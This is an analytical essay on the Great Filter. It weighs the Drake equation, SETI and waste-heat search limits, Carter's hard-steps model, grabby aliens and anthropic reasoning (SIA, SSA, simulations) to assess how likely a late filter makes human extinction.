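The usual estimate comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to get the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy. These include the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and the number of years a civilization stays detectable. People normally enter one best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show how this can hide a substantial chance of an empty galaxy. In it, nine factors each lie somewhere between 0 and 0.2,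 with every value equally likely. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Drawing the factors at random from their ranges instead gives an empty galaxy about 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

They then did the same with real estimates. Of the published figures for the number of civilizations in the galaxy, 64% are above 100. But when they recombined the published values for the separate factors, about 30% of the results were below one civilization per galaxy.

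Finally they used their own judgment of what science knows. Most of the uncertainty concerns the origin of life, where they argue that plausible rates span at least 200 orders of magnitude. They centered their distribution on an optimistic value, one origin per habitable planet, and gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average number of civilizations in the galaxy was 27 million, yet the probability that we are alone in the galaxy was 52%, and in the observable universe 38%. Silence raises both figures, by an amount that depends on what we think we have observed:

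| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| None within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in a large survey of galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement has ever reached our region | 99.6% | 85% |

The update also suggests that the filter probably lies at the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues' median for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the observation used, while their median for the lifetime of a detectable civilization falls by a factor of about 2 at most. The expected number of detectable civilizations is a product of such factors, and evidence that a product is small mostly lowers our estimate of the factor we knew least about. They conclude that the silence is only very weak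 evidence that we will soon go extinct.

The reasoning carries over to the worked example, although a detectable lifetime is not the same as q. If we replace the two values of p with a prior that spreads credence evenly over every power of ten from 1 down to 10⁻²⁰⁰, the probability of silence is about 89% when q is 0.5 and 99% when q is 10⁻²⁰. The Bayes factor is therefore 1.1, which raises the managers' 1% to 1.1%.

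This result depends on the claim that we are deeply ignorant about biology. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their conclusion can change if the early factors are uncertain by less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance that a civilization becomes detectable is radically uncertain. They let that chance vary by only two orders of magnitude, while admitting that nobody has clear arguments for the range. Some authors still use much narrower ranges for the early steps. Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, puts the chance of each step, given the one before, between a tenth and one. Anyone who believes that can't explain the silence with an early filter, and should read it as a serious warning about what comes later. But Bertolami supports the range mainly on the grounds that each step is the natural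 setting for the next, and planets may well be the best place for life to start even if life starts on fewer than a tenth of them.

*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) varied eight parameters and counted a combination as a solution if it put the chance of contact at 5% or less. The solutions leaned toward civilizations with a short space age but otherwise formed a continuum without distinct clusters. That lean is partly a result of the range chosen for each parameter, since the ranges affect how many combinations of each kind are counted. Any other prior would also influence the result, so the paper is weaker evidence for the other side than it might seem.

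### What the searches have excluded

All of this assumes that the sky is empty. Radio astronomers have searched only a small part of what they would need to, and they mostly look for civilizations not far above our own level. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) covers more than 70,000 stars and 100 million candidate signals, every one of which came from human technology. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1 in 16,000 stars within 20,000 light-years have a transmitter that the search could detect. Such a transmitter would have to concentrate its power in a very narrow band, point at Earth all the time, and be over 2,000 times as strong as the planetary radar at Arecibo, once the most powerful transmitter on Earth. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) extends the count to some 300,000 stars that happened to lie in the background of radio surveys. When a search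 of n stars finds nothing, the 95% upper limit on the fraction with detectable transmitters is about 3/n, which here is 1 in 100,000 for transmitters of similar strength. Weaker transmitters are detectable only at much shorter distances. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026), which describes a search in the direction opposite the Sun, gives a maximum range of between 32 and 79 light-years for a transmitter like Arecibo's.

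Civilizations may also spread their power over many frequencies, as our own transmitters increasingly do. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) looked for such emission within about 330 light-years. Of 51 radio sources that seemed to coincide with a star, 50 were known natural emitters and the other turned out not to be at the star. The typical detection limit was 400 million watts per hertz, and Croft cites an estimate of about 400 watts per hertz for all of Earth's present leakage. Leakage like Earth's would therefore have to be a million times stronger for this search to detect it at a typical star. These results barely constrain p and have little to do with q.

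Searches for waste heat are better suited to finding the civilizations that the Great Filter is about. A civilization that surrounded its star with a swarm of solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere, would have to shed the energy it used as heat, so the swarm would glow in the infrared. Project Hephaistos searched about 5 million stars and reported seven candidates in 2024 and three more later. Astronomers traced the infrared light of one to a distant galaxy behind the star. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked the other nine in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*. They found significant background contamination in two, weaker signs of it in five, and no obvious contamination in two. The last two need better observations before anyone can rule them out, though distant dusty galaxies remain the likelier explanation.

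Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, used data on 19,617 galaxies to show that at most about 1 in 6,200 can be turning a fifth or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at around room temperature. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that this method can only set an upper limit on the heat, not identify candidates, and that it discards the galaxies whose natural glow most resembles waste heat. Huang and colleagues found nearly the same limits when they included those galaxies. Curtis and colleagues instead modeled the stars, dust and black holes of 129 galaxies one by one. None needed a Dyson sphere component, which puts the share of galaxies with Dyson swarms collecting a quarter of the starlight below 2.6%.

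These limits are much weaker than the claim that N × p × q is at most about 1. The observable universe has about 100 billion galaxies, so a limit of 1 in 6,200 allows 16 million galaxy-wide civilizations. The stronger claim rests on Hanson's argument that expanding civilizations would cross between galaxies and would have reached us by now. For someone who doubts that such journeys are possible, only the weaker limit applies. That limit is still strict if p is high. If p were 10⁻⁵, each galaxy would have a million civilizations at our stage, and the survey's limit would allow no more than about 1 in 6 billion of them to take over its galaxy's starlight.

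Astronomers may also be looking for the wrong thing. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that a civilization trying to get the most computation out of its energy would run its machines cold, and that searches for warm swarms around stars and for completely enclosed galaxies would both miss the faint, spread-out heat. Wideband radio observations would also miss artificial broadcasts, because a galaxy's natural emission would drown them out, as *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) notes.

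Suppose the managers allow a 10% chance that we would have missed even a universe full of expanding civilizations. With even odds on p, this lowers the final probability of the low q only slightly, from 2% to 1.8%. With 99% on the high p, it lowers that probability from 50% to 8.5%. A 10% chance of missing the civilizations keeps the Bayes factor for a late filter below 10, however sure the managers are that life and intelligence arise easily.

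## What the timing of life on Earth shows

To get a large Bayes factor from the empty sky, the adviser must first show that life and intelligence arise easily. Astronomers know of only one planet where they have arisen, and a single success is compatible with almost any success rate. But geologists know roughly when the main events in Earth's history happened, and those dates may show how hard the events were. The harder they were, the smaller p is, and the less of the Great Filter has to lie ahead of us.

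### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 Carter, who first thought of the doomsday argument, pointed out that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's steady burning, which will last about 10 billion years. The Sun's lifetime depends on its nuclear fuel, while the time humans took to appear depended on evolution, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be of similar length. Carter's explanation was that intelligent life typically takes far longer to evolve than a star like the Sun allows, so it appears on very few planets. Observers exist only on those planets, and they will usually find that evolution has used up much of the time available. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, Carter argued, we should have found ourselves on a much younger Earth.

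In Carter's model, evolution has to complete several steps in order. A step is "hard" if its average waiting time is much longer than the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares this to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen. The chance of completing one hard step within a time t is roughly t divided by the step's average waiting time. For n hard steps these chances multiply, so:

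chance of completing n hard steps by time t = constant × tⁿ

With five steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 32.

On the rare planets that complete them all, the steps tend to be evenly spaced. If a hard step happens at all before time runs out, it is about equally likely to happen at any moment, so the dates of n completed steps are like n points dropped at random on a line. The points cut the line into n + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length. If the planet stays habitable for a time T, then:

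average gap = T ÷ (n + 1)

The last gap, the time left after the final step, averages about 0.9 billion years for five steps in 5.5 billion years. This average does not depend on how difficult the steps are. On planets that complete both, a step with an average waiting time of a trillion years typically takes no longer than one with an average of 100 billion.

### How well Earth fits

Carter at first assumed Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Later climate models showed that complex life may have only about another billion years, because the Sun is slowly brightening, and by 2007 Carter favored five or six steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces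 oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.9 billion that the hard-steps model predicts.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the model makes the gaps equal only on average. If five dates fell at random, the longest of the four gaps between them would be less than three times the shortest only about one time in ten. The longest gaps between the candidates are only two to three times the shortest, so Earth's record is more regular than the model would usually produce. One likely reason is that researchers have used even spacing as a test of which steps to include. They also disagree about which steps belong on the list. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) leaves out photosynthesis and animals and includes sex.

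The date of our own arrival is also weak evidence about the number of steps. If 0.9 billion years remain out of 5.5 billion, six steps fit that date best, but only about 2.5 times as well as one step. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and found that plants could survive for up to about 1.8 billion more years. If that much time remains, three steps fit best, but only about 1.5 times as well as one.

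### A model of expanding civilizations

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) applies the hard-steps rule to the whole universe. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth has a million times the chance of producing a civilization. Most civilizations should therefore appear in the distant future. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is among the earliest 1% of civilizations, which needs an explanation.

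Their explanation is that some civilizations expand quickly, last indefinitely and visibly change the regions they control. Once they fill the universe, no newcomer can arise in an empty region, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have arrived early. The model needs three numbers:

- The number of hard steps comes from Earth's history. Our remaining time suggests about 4 and the early start of life about 12, and Hanson and colleagues settle on 6.
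- The rate at which expanding civilizations appear comes from assuming that our own date is typical of the dates when they start.
- Their speed comes from the fact that we don't see any. Slow expansion would leave huge altered regions in our sky. If they travel at more than about half the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, and few observers ever get to see them coming.

Hanson and colleagues estimate that such civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, that there is about one for every million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

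If they are right, the empty sky is slightly weaker evidence than it seemed. The 100 billion galaxies in the observable universe would produce about 100,000 expanding civilizations, or one per million galaxies, and we would still see none. The limit on p × q would then be about 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 10⁻²², which still requires an enormous filter somewhere.

We cannot locate that filter from the model, because none of the three numbers determines q, the fraction of civilizations that go on to expand. To expect even one other civilization ever to have existed in the Milky Way, we would have to assume that q is below 1 in 10,000. To expect one that is active now, we would have to assume that q is below 1 in 10 million, even if each civilization lasts a million years. People who hope for a radio signal should therefore be pessimistic about humanity's prospects of expanding. If the galaxy has no other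 civilizations, q could still be high.

Hanson and colleagues accept that the puzzle of our early arrival goes away if there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for very long. Haqq-Misra and Wolf give Earth a longer future, which lowers the estimated number of steps toward that range. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the model's impact suffers because it relies on an account of evolution that Mills and colleagues have since criticized.

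### Whether the steps were hard at all

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily, because he found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed us for billions of years. Mills and colleagues, who include Earth scientists, reply that a lack of oxygen would have. The atmosphere contained almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of Earth's history, and reached close to its present level only about 400 million years ago. People can't live permanently with less than about 53–59% of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88%. On this view, we arrived late because Earth was uninhabitable for us during the first 91% of its history.

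The other main sign of hard steps is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for this. The first is that evidence of other attempts may have disappeared. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic machinery by absorbing bacteria over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once, until they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing around 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know. The second is that the first success may have prevented later ones, either by taking all the available space or by changing the environment. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for instance, destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began.

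Mills and colleagues offer an explanation of the long delays that does not rely on rare chance events. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had said that something close to this could overturn Carter's conclusion, but Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their explanation works only if the rise of oxygen was itself likely. They cite models in which oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had evolved, and they accept that if its rise was unlikely, there would still be hard steps, but geological ones.

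Carter had answered an earlier version of the oxygen objection in 2007, suggesting that oxygen rose because of a hard biological step. The evolution of sex, for example, may have sped up evolution and filled new habitats with organisms whose buried remains kept carbon from recombining with oxygen. The oxygen objection may also replace Carter's coincidence with a similar one, since there is no obvious reason why a planet should take about as long to build up oxygen as its star takes to overheat it. Mills and colleagues suggest that other planets may build up oxygen much faster than Earth did.

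Telescopes may be able to settle whether there were hard steps. If there were none, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets. By Hanson's reasoning about Mars, finding that they are common would be bad news, because it would suggest that more of the obstacles to a lasting civilization are still ahead of us.

### Life's early start

Life seems to have begun soon after Earth had oceans. This suggests that life begins easily, but an early start may also be necessary for observers to evolve. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, gives the example of a planet like ours on which evolution always takes 3.7 billion years to go from first life to intelligence. If life starts too late there, the planet overheats before intelligence evolves.

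Brewer and colleagues show how little the early date proves even without that complication. Suppose that life starts at an average rate of λ times per billion years on each of N habitable planets, and that on ours it took a time t. Under their rule for reasoning from one's own existence, the probability of our evidence is proportional to:

(1 − e^(−NλT)) × λe^(−λt) ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))

The first bracket is the chance that life starts anywhere. The rest describes how likely life is to start at time t on a planet where it starts at all. If λ is large, life almost always starts early. As λ gets smaller, this part levels off at 1/T rather than falling to zero, because on the few planets where life starts, it is equally likely to start at any moment.

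Brewer and colleagues take t to be 0.5 billion years. With T at 5.5 billion years, our evidence is only about four times as probable under the best-fitting rate as under a rate a billion times lower. The first bracket begins to count against low rates only when N × λ × T falls to about 1. With 10²² planets, life's early start is therefore compatible with life having begun on just a handful of them. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) likewise found that the answer depends mainly on the prior.

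Kipping gets a larger factor by using an earlier date. A recent genetic study put the last common ancestor of all living things at 4.2 billion years ago, only about 200 million years after the oceans formed. This gives odds of at least 13:1 in favor of life starting quickly on planets like Earth, though Kipping warns that the date may turn out to be wrong and that such planets may be rare. The calculation also treats everything between the first life and intelligence as a single slow process. With four hard steps instead, the same method gives less than 6:1, because the first of many hard steps has to come early on any planet that completes them all.

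Under the assumptions of the Mars example, even the full 13:1 would raise the probability of the low q only from 2% to 2.8%, which would hardly change the managers' position. Whitmire (2025) argues in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* that life starts easily, but concedes that its early start on Earth cannot show this and relies instead on the fact that it started here at all.

### How hard the steps were

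Suppose that Carter is right and there were five equally hard steps. The dates cannot show whether they were hard enough to explain the empty sky:

| Average waiting time for each step | Chance that a planet completes all five | Average time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times the habitable period | About 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 billion years |
| 10,000 times | About 10⁻²² | 0.9 billion years |
| 400,000 times | About 10⁻³⁰ | 0.9 billion years |

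The top and bottom rows show the managers' two values of p. Both values predict the same dates, so the Bayes factor between them is 1.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reach a more definite conclusion, that there is a substantial probability that fewer than 1 in 10²⁴ habitable planets produce intelligent life. They begin with a prior that spreads credence evenly over the powers of ten for each step's waiting time. The dates aren't evidence against even the longest times, and much of that credence therefore remains. They allow such long times because a step might need a particular combination of yes-or-no features to come together at once. Each extra feature would then halve the step's rate, and 100 extra features would divide it by about 10³⁰. But nobody knows whether any step in our past was like that, and we can't learn this from the dates.

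Carter's argument is therefore some evidence that p is well below 1, unless something like oxygen caused the delay. But it isn't evidence that p is below 10⁻²², so the dates give managers who are already sure of the high p no reason to worry less about a late filter.

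## What our existence adds to the empty sky

We can't tell from the dates in Earth's history whether p, the chance that a suitable planet produces a civilization at our stage, is small or astronomically small. Our existence may be better evidence. A universe with a high p contains vastly more people at our stage than one with a low p, so someone who accepts SIA should expect p to be high. But the sky looks empty, so if p is high, nearly all civilizations at our stage must fail to spread.

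The argument comes from Katja Grace's 2010 honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*. It was unwelcome to people who had relied on SIA to escape the doomsday argument, including Hanson. In *Very Bad News*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that Grace had shown that SIA implies doom through a different argument, and that he had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity.

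### Three planets and three stages

Grace explains the argument with a toy universe of three planets. Each planet can pass through three stages: life, intelligence like ours, and colonization of space. One planet always gets through all three, which stands for the small chance of success. There are three possible worlds, which differ only in where a filter stops the other two planets.

| Position of the filter | Planets that reach life | Planets that reach our stage | Planets that colonize space | Total |
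|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between life and intelligence | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Suppose the three worlds are initially equally likely, and each entry in the table represents one population you might belong to. Under SIA, if you know only that you exist, you should weight the worlds by their totals, which gives odds of 3:5:7. You then learn that you are at the middle stage. The chance of that is 1/3 in the first world, 1/5 in the second and 3/7 in the third, and multiplying by these chances changes the odds to 1:1:3. The probability that the filter lies ahead of us rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

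The effect is small only because the universe has three planets. With a realistic number, the 3 in the final odds would be enormous.

SIA canceled the doomsday argument from birth rank because the possible futures in that argument all had the same number of people in our position and differed only in how many came later. The possible worlds in Grace's argument differ in how many planets reach our stage, so nothing cancels the extra weight SIA gives to the world with the late filter.

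### A factor of 10²⁵

In the worked example for the empty sky, with N at 10²², silence alone raised the managers' probability for the low q from 1% to about 2%. SIA adds one more multiplication, by the expected number of civilizations at our stage, N × p:

| p | q | Prior | Civilizations at our stage | Chance of an empty sky | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.5 | 49.5% | 10⁻⁸ | Almost 100% | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
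| 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.5% | 10⁻⁸ | Almost 100% | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 49.5% | 10¹⁷ | Effectively zero | Effectively zero |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.5% | 10¹⁷ | 99.9% | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

The high p gains a factor of 10²⁵ over the low p. The last row then outweighs the first by about 10²³ to 1, so the managers should be practically certain that q is low. Their prior hardly matters, because they would still think a low q improbable only if they had initially given it a probability below about 1 in 10²⁵.

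Xu and Shulman (2021), in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, quote Grace making the same point. Suppose someone assigns only a one-in-a-billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead of us, and otherwise expects the remaining obstacles to stop no more than about nine in ten civilizations. After applying SIA, this person should be fairly confident that a large filter lies ahead.

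The calculation ignores time. Suppose life everywhere took about as long to reach our stage as it did on Earth, and nothing stops civilizations from expanding. The universe would now contain as many civilizations at our stage as it would with a late filter, and we would see none of them because they would all be about to start expanding. SIA gives this possibility the same factor of 10²⁵, so the choice between it and a late filter depends on their priors. This possibility should have a very low prior, because planets differ in age by billions of years and a huge number of civilizations would have had to reach this point at almost the same time.

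The argument also does not identify the cause of failure. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* starts from the same conflict between SIA and the silence, and concludes that anyone who accepts SIA must assume that something suppresses observers. It takes this as tacit support for its own candidate, a kind of destructive infection.

### What other sampling rules imply

Grace compared SIA with two other rules. One is Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC), under which your evidence is that somebody, somewhere, has exactly your experiences. The chance of this rises with the number of people at our stage, so FNC generally gives results similar to SIA's.

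The other rule is SSA, and its verdict depends on the reference class. Under SSA, a world gains weight if people like us make up a larger share of the class. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a summary of the thesis, Grace explains how the choice of class affects the answer:

- If the class includes our distant descendants, a late filter makes us a larger share of it by reducing their number. This is essentially the doomsday argument.
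- If the class reaches back to creatures at earlier stages, a strong early filter makes us a tiny share, because so many of those creatures never get any further. SSA then favors a weaker early filter, and the silence implies that a weaker early filter means a stronger late one.
- If the class contains only people at our stage, neither effect occurs.

Grace concluded that we should expect a greater risk of extinction if we are confident that one of the three rules is right. But in the thesis, SSA gives different results with some parameters, so the rules agree less than the summary's title suggests. Someone who uses SSA with a reference class of people at our stage has no reason to raise their estimate of extinction risk.

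The rules can give very different results. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* applied several of them to the same prior, which was about evenly split on whether to expect at least one civilization in a region the size of the observable universe. The calculation also accounted for when we arrived and for the absence of visible expanding civilizations. Under SIA, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe fell below 0.1%. Under SSA, with a reference class of civilizations that have not begun to expand, it rose to 85%.

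The rule Brewer and colleagues propose can fall in between. If we count only people at our stage, their rule gives a universe weight in proportion to the chance that it contains any such people. In the managers' example, this chance is about 10⁻⁸ if p is low and practically 1 if p is high, so the high p gains a factor of 10⁸ instead of 10²⁵. This still makes the low q almost certain. But the calculation assumes that nothing exists beyond the part of the universe we can observe. If the whole universe is many billions of times larger, somebody will exist somewhere even if p is 10⁻³⁰. The factor is then close to 1, and the managers are back at 2%.

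### Dividing by q

Grace's argument shows which way SIA moves q. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, worked out how far. In their model, a fraction q of civilizations at our stage go on to expand in all directions at a speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. Each expanding civilization fills a growing sphere, whose volume is proportional to v³. Since no civilization like ours can arise inside such a sphere, the number that find themselves in our position is proportional to:

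p × e^(−k × p × q × v³)

The first p represents the civilizations that could arise, and the exponential is the fraction of space that is still empty. The constant k depends on the history of the universe. (Olson and Ord use the rate at which civilizations appear in a given volume, which is proportional to p.)

They are radically uncertain about p, so their prior treats every power of ten as equally likely over a very wide range. This makes the prior proportional to 1/p. SIA multiplies the prior by the number of civilizations in our position, and the p in front of the exponential cancels the 1/p. Adding up what remains over all values of p gives 1 ÷ (k × q × v³). Apart from a rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the result is:

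new weight on q = old weight ÷ q

new weight on v = old weight ÷ v³

This is because civilizations like ours can arise only in space that expanding civilizations haven't taken over. If q is half as large, twice as many civilizations can reach our stage before the expanding ones crowd them out. Slower expansion also lets more civilizations reach our stage, because it leaves more space empty for longer. The update so far relies only on the fact that nobody has taken over our part of space, not on any search of the sky.

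To find the new average of q, multiply each value by its new weight and add up the results. The q cancels the division by q, which leaves:

new mean of q = 1 ÷ (old average of 1/q)

This is the harmonic mean of the old distribution, and small values have a strong influence on it. Suppose someone gives even odds to a q of 0.9 and a q of 0.1. The old average of 1/q is halfway between 1.11 and 10, or 5.56, so the mean of q falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Other priors give very different results:

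| Prior on q | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that q is 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Uniform between 1% and 100% | 50.5% | 21% |
| Even odds on 0.9 and 0.1 | 50% | 18% |
| Uniform between one in a million and 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 99% on 0.5 and 1% on 10⁻²⁰ | 49.5% | 10⁻¹⁸ |

Someone who knows exactly what fraction of civilizations succeed has nothing to update. The pessimism comes entirely from uncertainty about that fraction, and mostly from the lowest values a person takes seriously. The last row uses the managers' own prior, and its result comes almost entirely from the 1% they placed on an extreme value invented as an example. With a uniform prior that ran down to zero, the average of 1/q would be infinite and the new mean would be zero.

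The Center on Long-Term Risk found the same division by q in a more detailed model, whose prior rules out any q below 1%. Of a million worlds drawn at random from this prior, the one that best fitted our evidence under SIA had about 2.5% of civilizations like ours expanding. In that world, roughly 7,000 expanding civilizations arise in each region the size of the observable universe, and they already control 22% of it. The worlds that fit best under SIA contain as many civilizations in our position as will fit, and many civilizations can still succeed in them.

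### Which failures become more likely

A low q could be harmless if civilizations usually survive and simply choose to stay at home. Olson and Ord argue that this offers no escape. They split q into the chances of getting past separate challenges:

q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

For example, q₁ could be the chance of surviving until the technology for expansion exists, and q₂ the chance that a surviving civilization then expands. If the priors on these chances are independent, dividing by q means dividing the weight on each possible value of q₁ by that value, and likewise for q₂. If each chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, its mean falls from 50% to 18%, and the mean of q falls from 25% to about 3%. Olson and Ord conclude that SIA makes every independent cause of failure more likely, including extinction, provided that all civilizations at our stage must face it. The argument does not make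 a danger peculiar to Earth more likely.

This conclusion requires a prior on p that extends high enough. Olson and Ord show that if someone is sure that expansion almost never happens, or is extremely slow, SIA does not change their estimates of q and v. Expanding civilizations then cannot crowd others out, so lowering the chance of survival makes no extra room. This matters even if the managers are not sure that expansion is so rare or slow, because SIA shifts weight toward worlds where it is.

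Suppose that the managers' 1% prior is now about survival: there is a 1% chance that only one civilization in 10²⁰ survives, and otherwise half of them do. The managers also allow a 10% chance that survivors would be invisible to us, perhaps because travel between stars is impossible, because nobody wants to expand or because searches would miss them. SIA makes the high p practically certain. Three combinations then fit the empty sky:

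| Would survivors be visible? | How many survive? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almost none | 90% × 1% = 0.9% |
| No | Half | 10% × 99% = 9.9% |
| No | Almost none | 10% × 1% = 0.1% |

The two rows in which almost nobody survives make up 1.0 of the total of 10.9, so the managers should raise their 1% to about 9%. The factor of 10²⁵ has no further effect because it multiplies all three rows equally. The adviser earlier needed a biologist to make the managers sure that p is high, but SIA is now enough. How much they should raise their 1% depends on the chance that survivors would be invisible. If they put that chance at 1%, the probability that almost nobody survives rises to 50%, but if they put it at 50%, the probability rises to only 2%.

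So SIA can make it nearly certain that civilizations like ours don't become visible, while leaving it quite unlikely that they die.

### Spacecraft speed as a test

Dividing by v³ has a much larger effect than dividing by q over ordinary ranges, and engineers may be able to check it. Olson and Ord imagine someone who hears two equally convincing lectures and leaves with even odds on a top practical speed of 0.1 or 0.9 of the speed of light. The slower speed leaves 9³, or 729, times as much room for civilizations like ours, so under SIA this person should be 99.9% sure of the slower speed.

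The test case was Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to another star at a fifth of the speed of light. If SIA and the model of the universe are right, the project should run into frustrating and unforeseen difficulties instead of opening the way to much faster craft. If high speeds start to look practical, the prediction fails, and the claim of increased risk to humanity loses its support because it comes from the same reasoning.

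The project has since stalled, but that tells us little about the speed limit, because a project can run out of money whether or not physics allows high speeds. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that its funding has dried up and that its director put it on hold. Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success Part I* (2026) replies that the first phase met its aim of looking for fatal problems with beam-driven propulsion and finding out whether credible solutions existed, and that the 2024 pause was meant to allow for restructuring and wider support.

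The empty sky also weakens the test. If expansion is slow and p is high, a good survey should find many civilizations that have not reached us yet, so finding none counts against slow expansion. Olson and Ord show that if a survey would detect a fraction s of the expanding civilizations whose light has reached us, and it detects none, the rule for speed becomes:

new weight on v = old weight ÷ (v³ + s × (1 − v³))

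If the survey would detect all of them, the bottom line equals 1 and we return to the original prior. If it would detect only a tenth, the person who heard the two lectures should be 88% sure of the slower speed, down from 99.9%. A discovery that 0.9 of the speed of light is practical would then count against SIA and the model by a factor of about 4, compared with 365 without the survey. Olson and Ord leave open what fraction existing data would have revealed.

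A survey doesn't restore the prior on q in the same way, because it limits only the product p × q, and p is uncertain enough to account for the whole change. Only the start of humanity's own expansion would restore it. That event has probability q, so observing it would add a factor of q that exactly cancels the division by q, but the information would come too late to help us.

### Simulated people

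The strongest objection to Grace's argument accepts SIA and applies it to more observers. Xu and Shulman, who do not endorse SIA, point out that the argument tacitly assumes that people in our position exist only on planets that have not yet sent out colonists. But a civilization that has filled many galaxies might run computer simulations of earlier history, containing people with experiences just like ours. If so, those simulated people also count as observers who could be us.

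The Center on Long-Term Risk cites an estimate by Bostrom that the resources of our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²⁹ simulated human lives every second. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived, and perhaps 10¹² will have lived by the time humanity could begin to expand. A civilization that controlled the supercluster could simulate 10¹² lives by using 10⁻¹⁷ of its resources for one second.

These simulations can exist only if some civilizations succeed. Xu and Shulman suppose that expansion would produce a trillion times as many simulated people in our position as there would be ordinary people in a universe where every civilization fails. Other things being equal, SIA then favors expansion with simulations by a trillion to one. Even someone who thinks there is only a one in a million chance that simulated people could be conscious would still favor it by a million to one.

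The effect on q is easy to calculate if each expanding civilization runs a fixed number of simulations. Nearly all people in our position are then simulated, and their number is proportional to the number of civilizations that succeed, which brings in an extra factor of q:

new weight on q = old weight × q ÷ q = old weight

The mean, which had dropped from 50% to 18%, returns to 50%. The Center on Long-Term Risk found this extra factor both for civilizations that simulate their own past and for those that simulate a representative sample of others.

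Xu and Shulman add that the number of simulated people depends on how much of the universe expanding civilizations eventually control. About one such civilization per reachable region would be enough to use nearly all resources. Beyond that point, the number of expanding civilizations makes little difference under SIA, so SIA gives no strong reason to expect a late filter for civilizations outside simulations. The sky is also much weaker evidence, because if we are simulated, the stars we see are part of the simulation.

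One could reasonably object that a philosophical argument should never shift anyone's odds by a factor of a trillion, but this objection applies even more strongly to Grace's argument, which requires a factor of 10²⁵.

### If we are simulated, and if we are not

In the online discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, one commenter defends the late filter by pointing out that SIA still implies doom for us whether or not we are simulated. If we are not, the simulated people drop out of the count, and SIA again favors worlds with as many ordinary civilizations at our stage as possible. A world has room for more of these civilizations if most of them fail, so SIA still supports a late filter.

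If we are simulated, our simulation will probably be short. Simulating one young civilization takes far less computing power than simulating its descendants as they spread across the galaxies, so short simulations should be much more common. Whoever runs ours may switch it off before we reach other stars.

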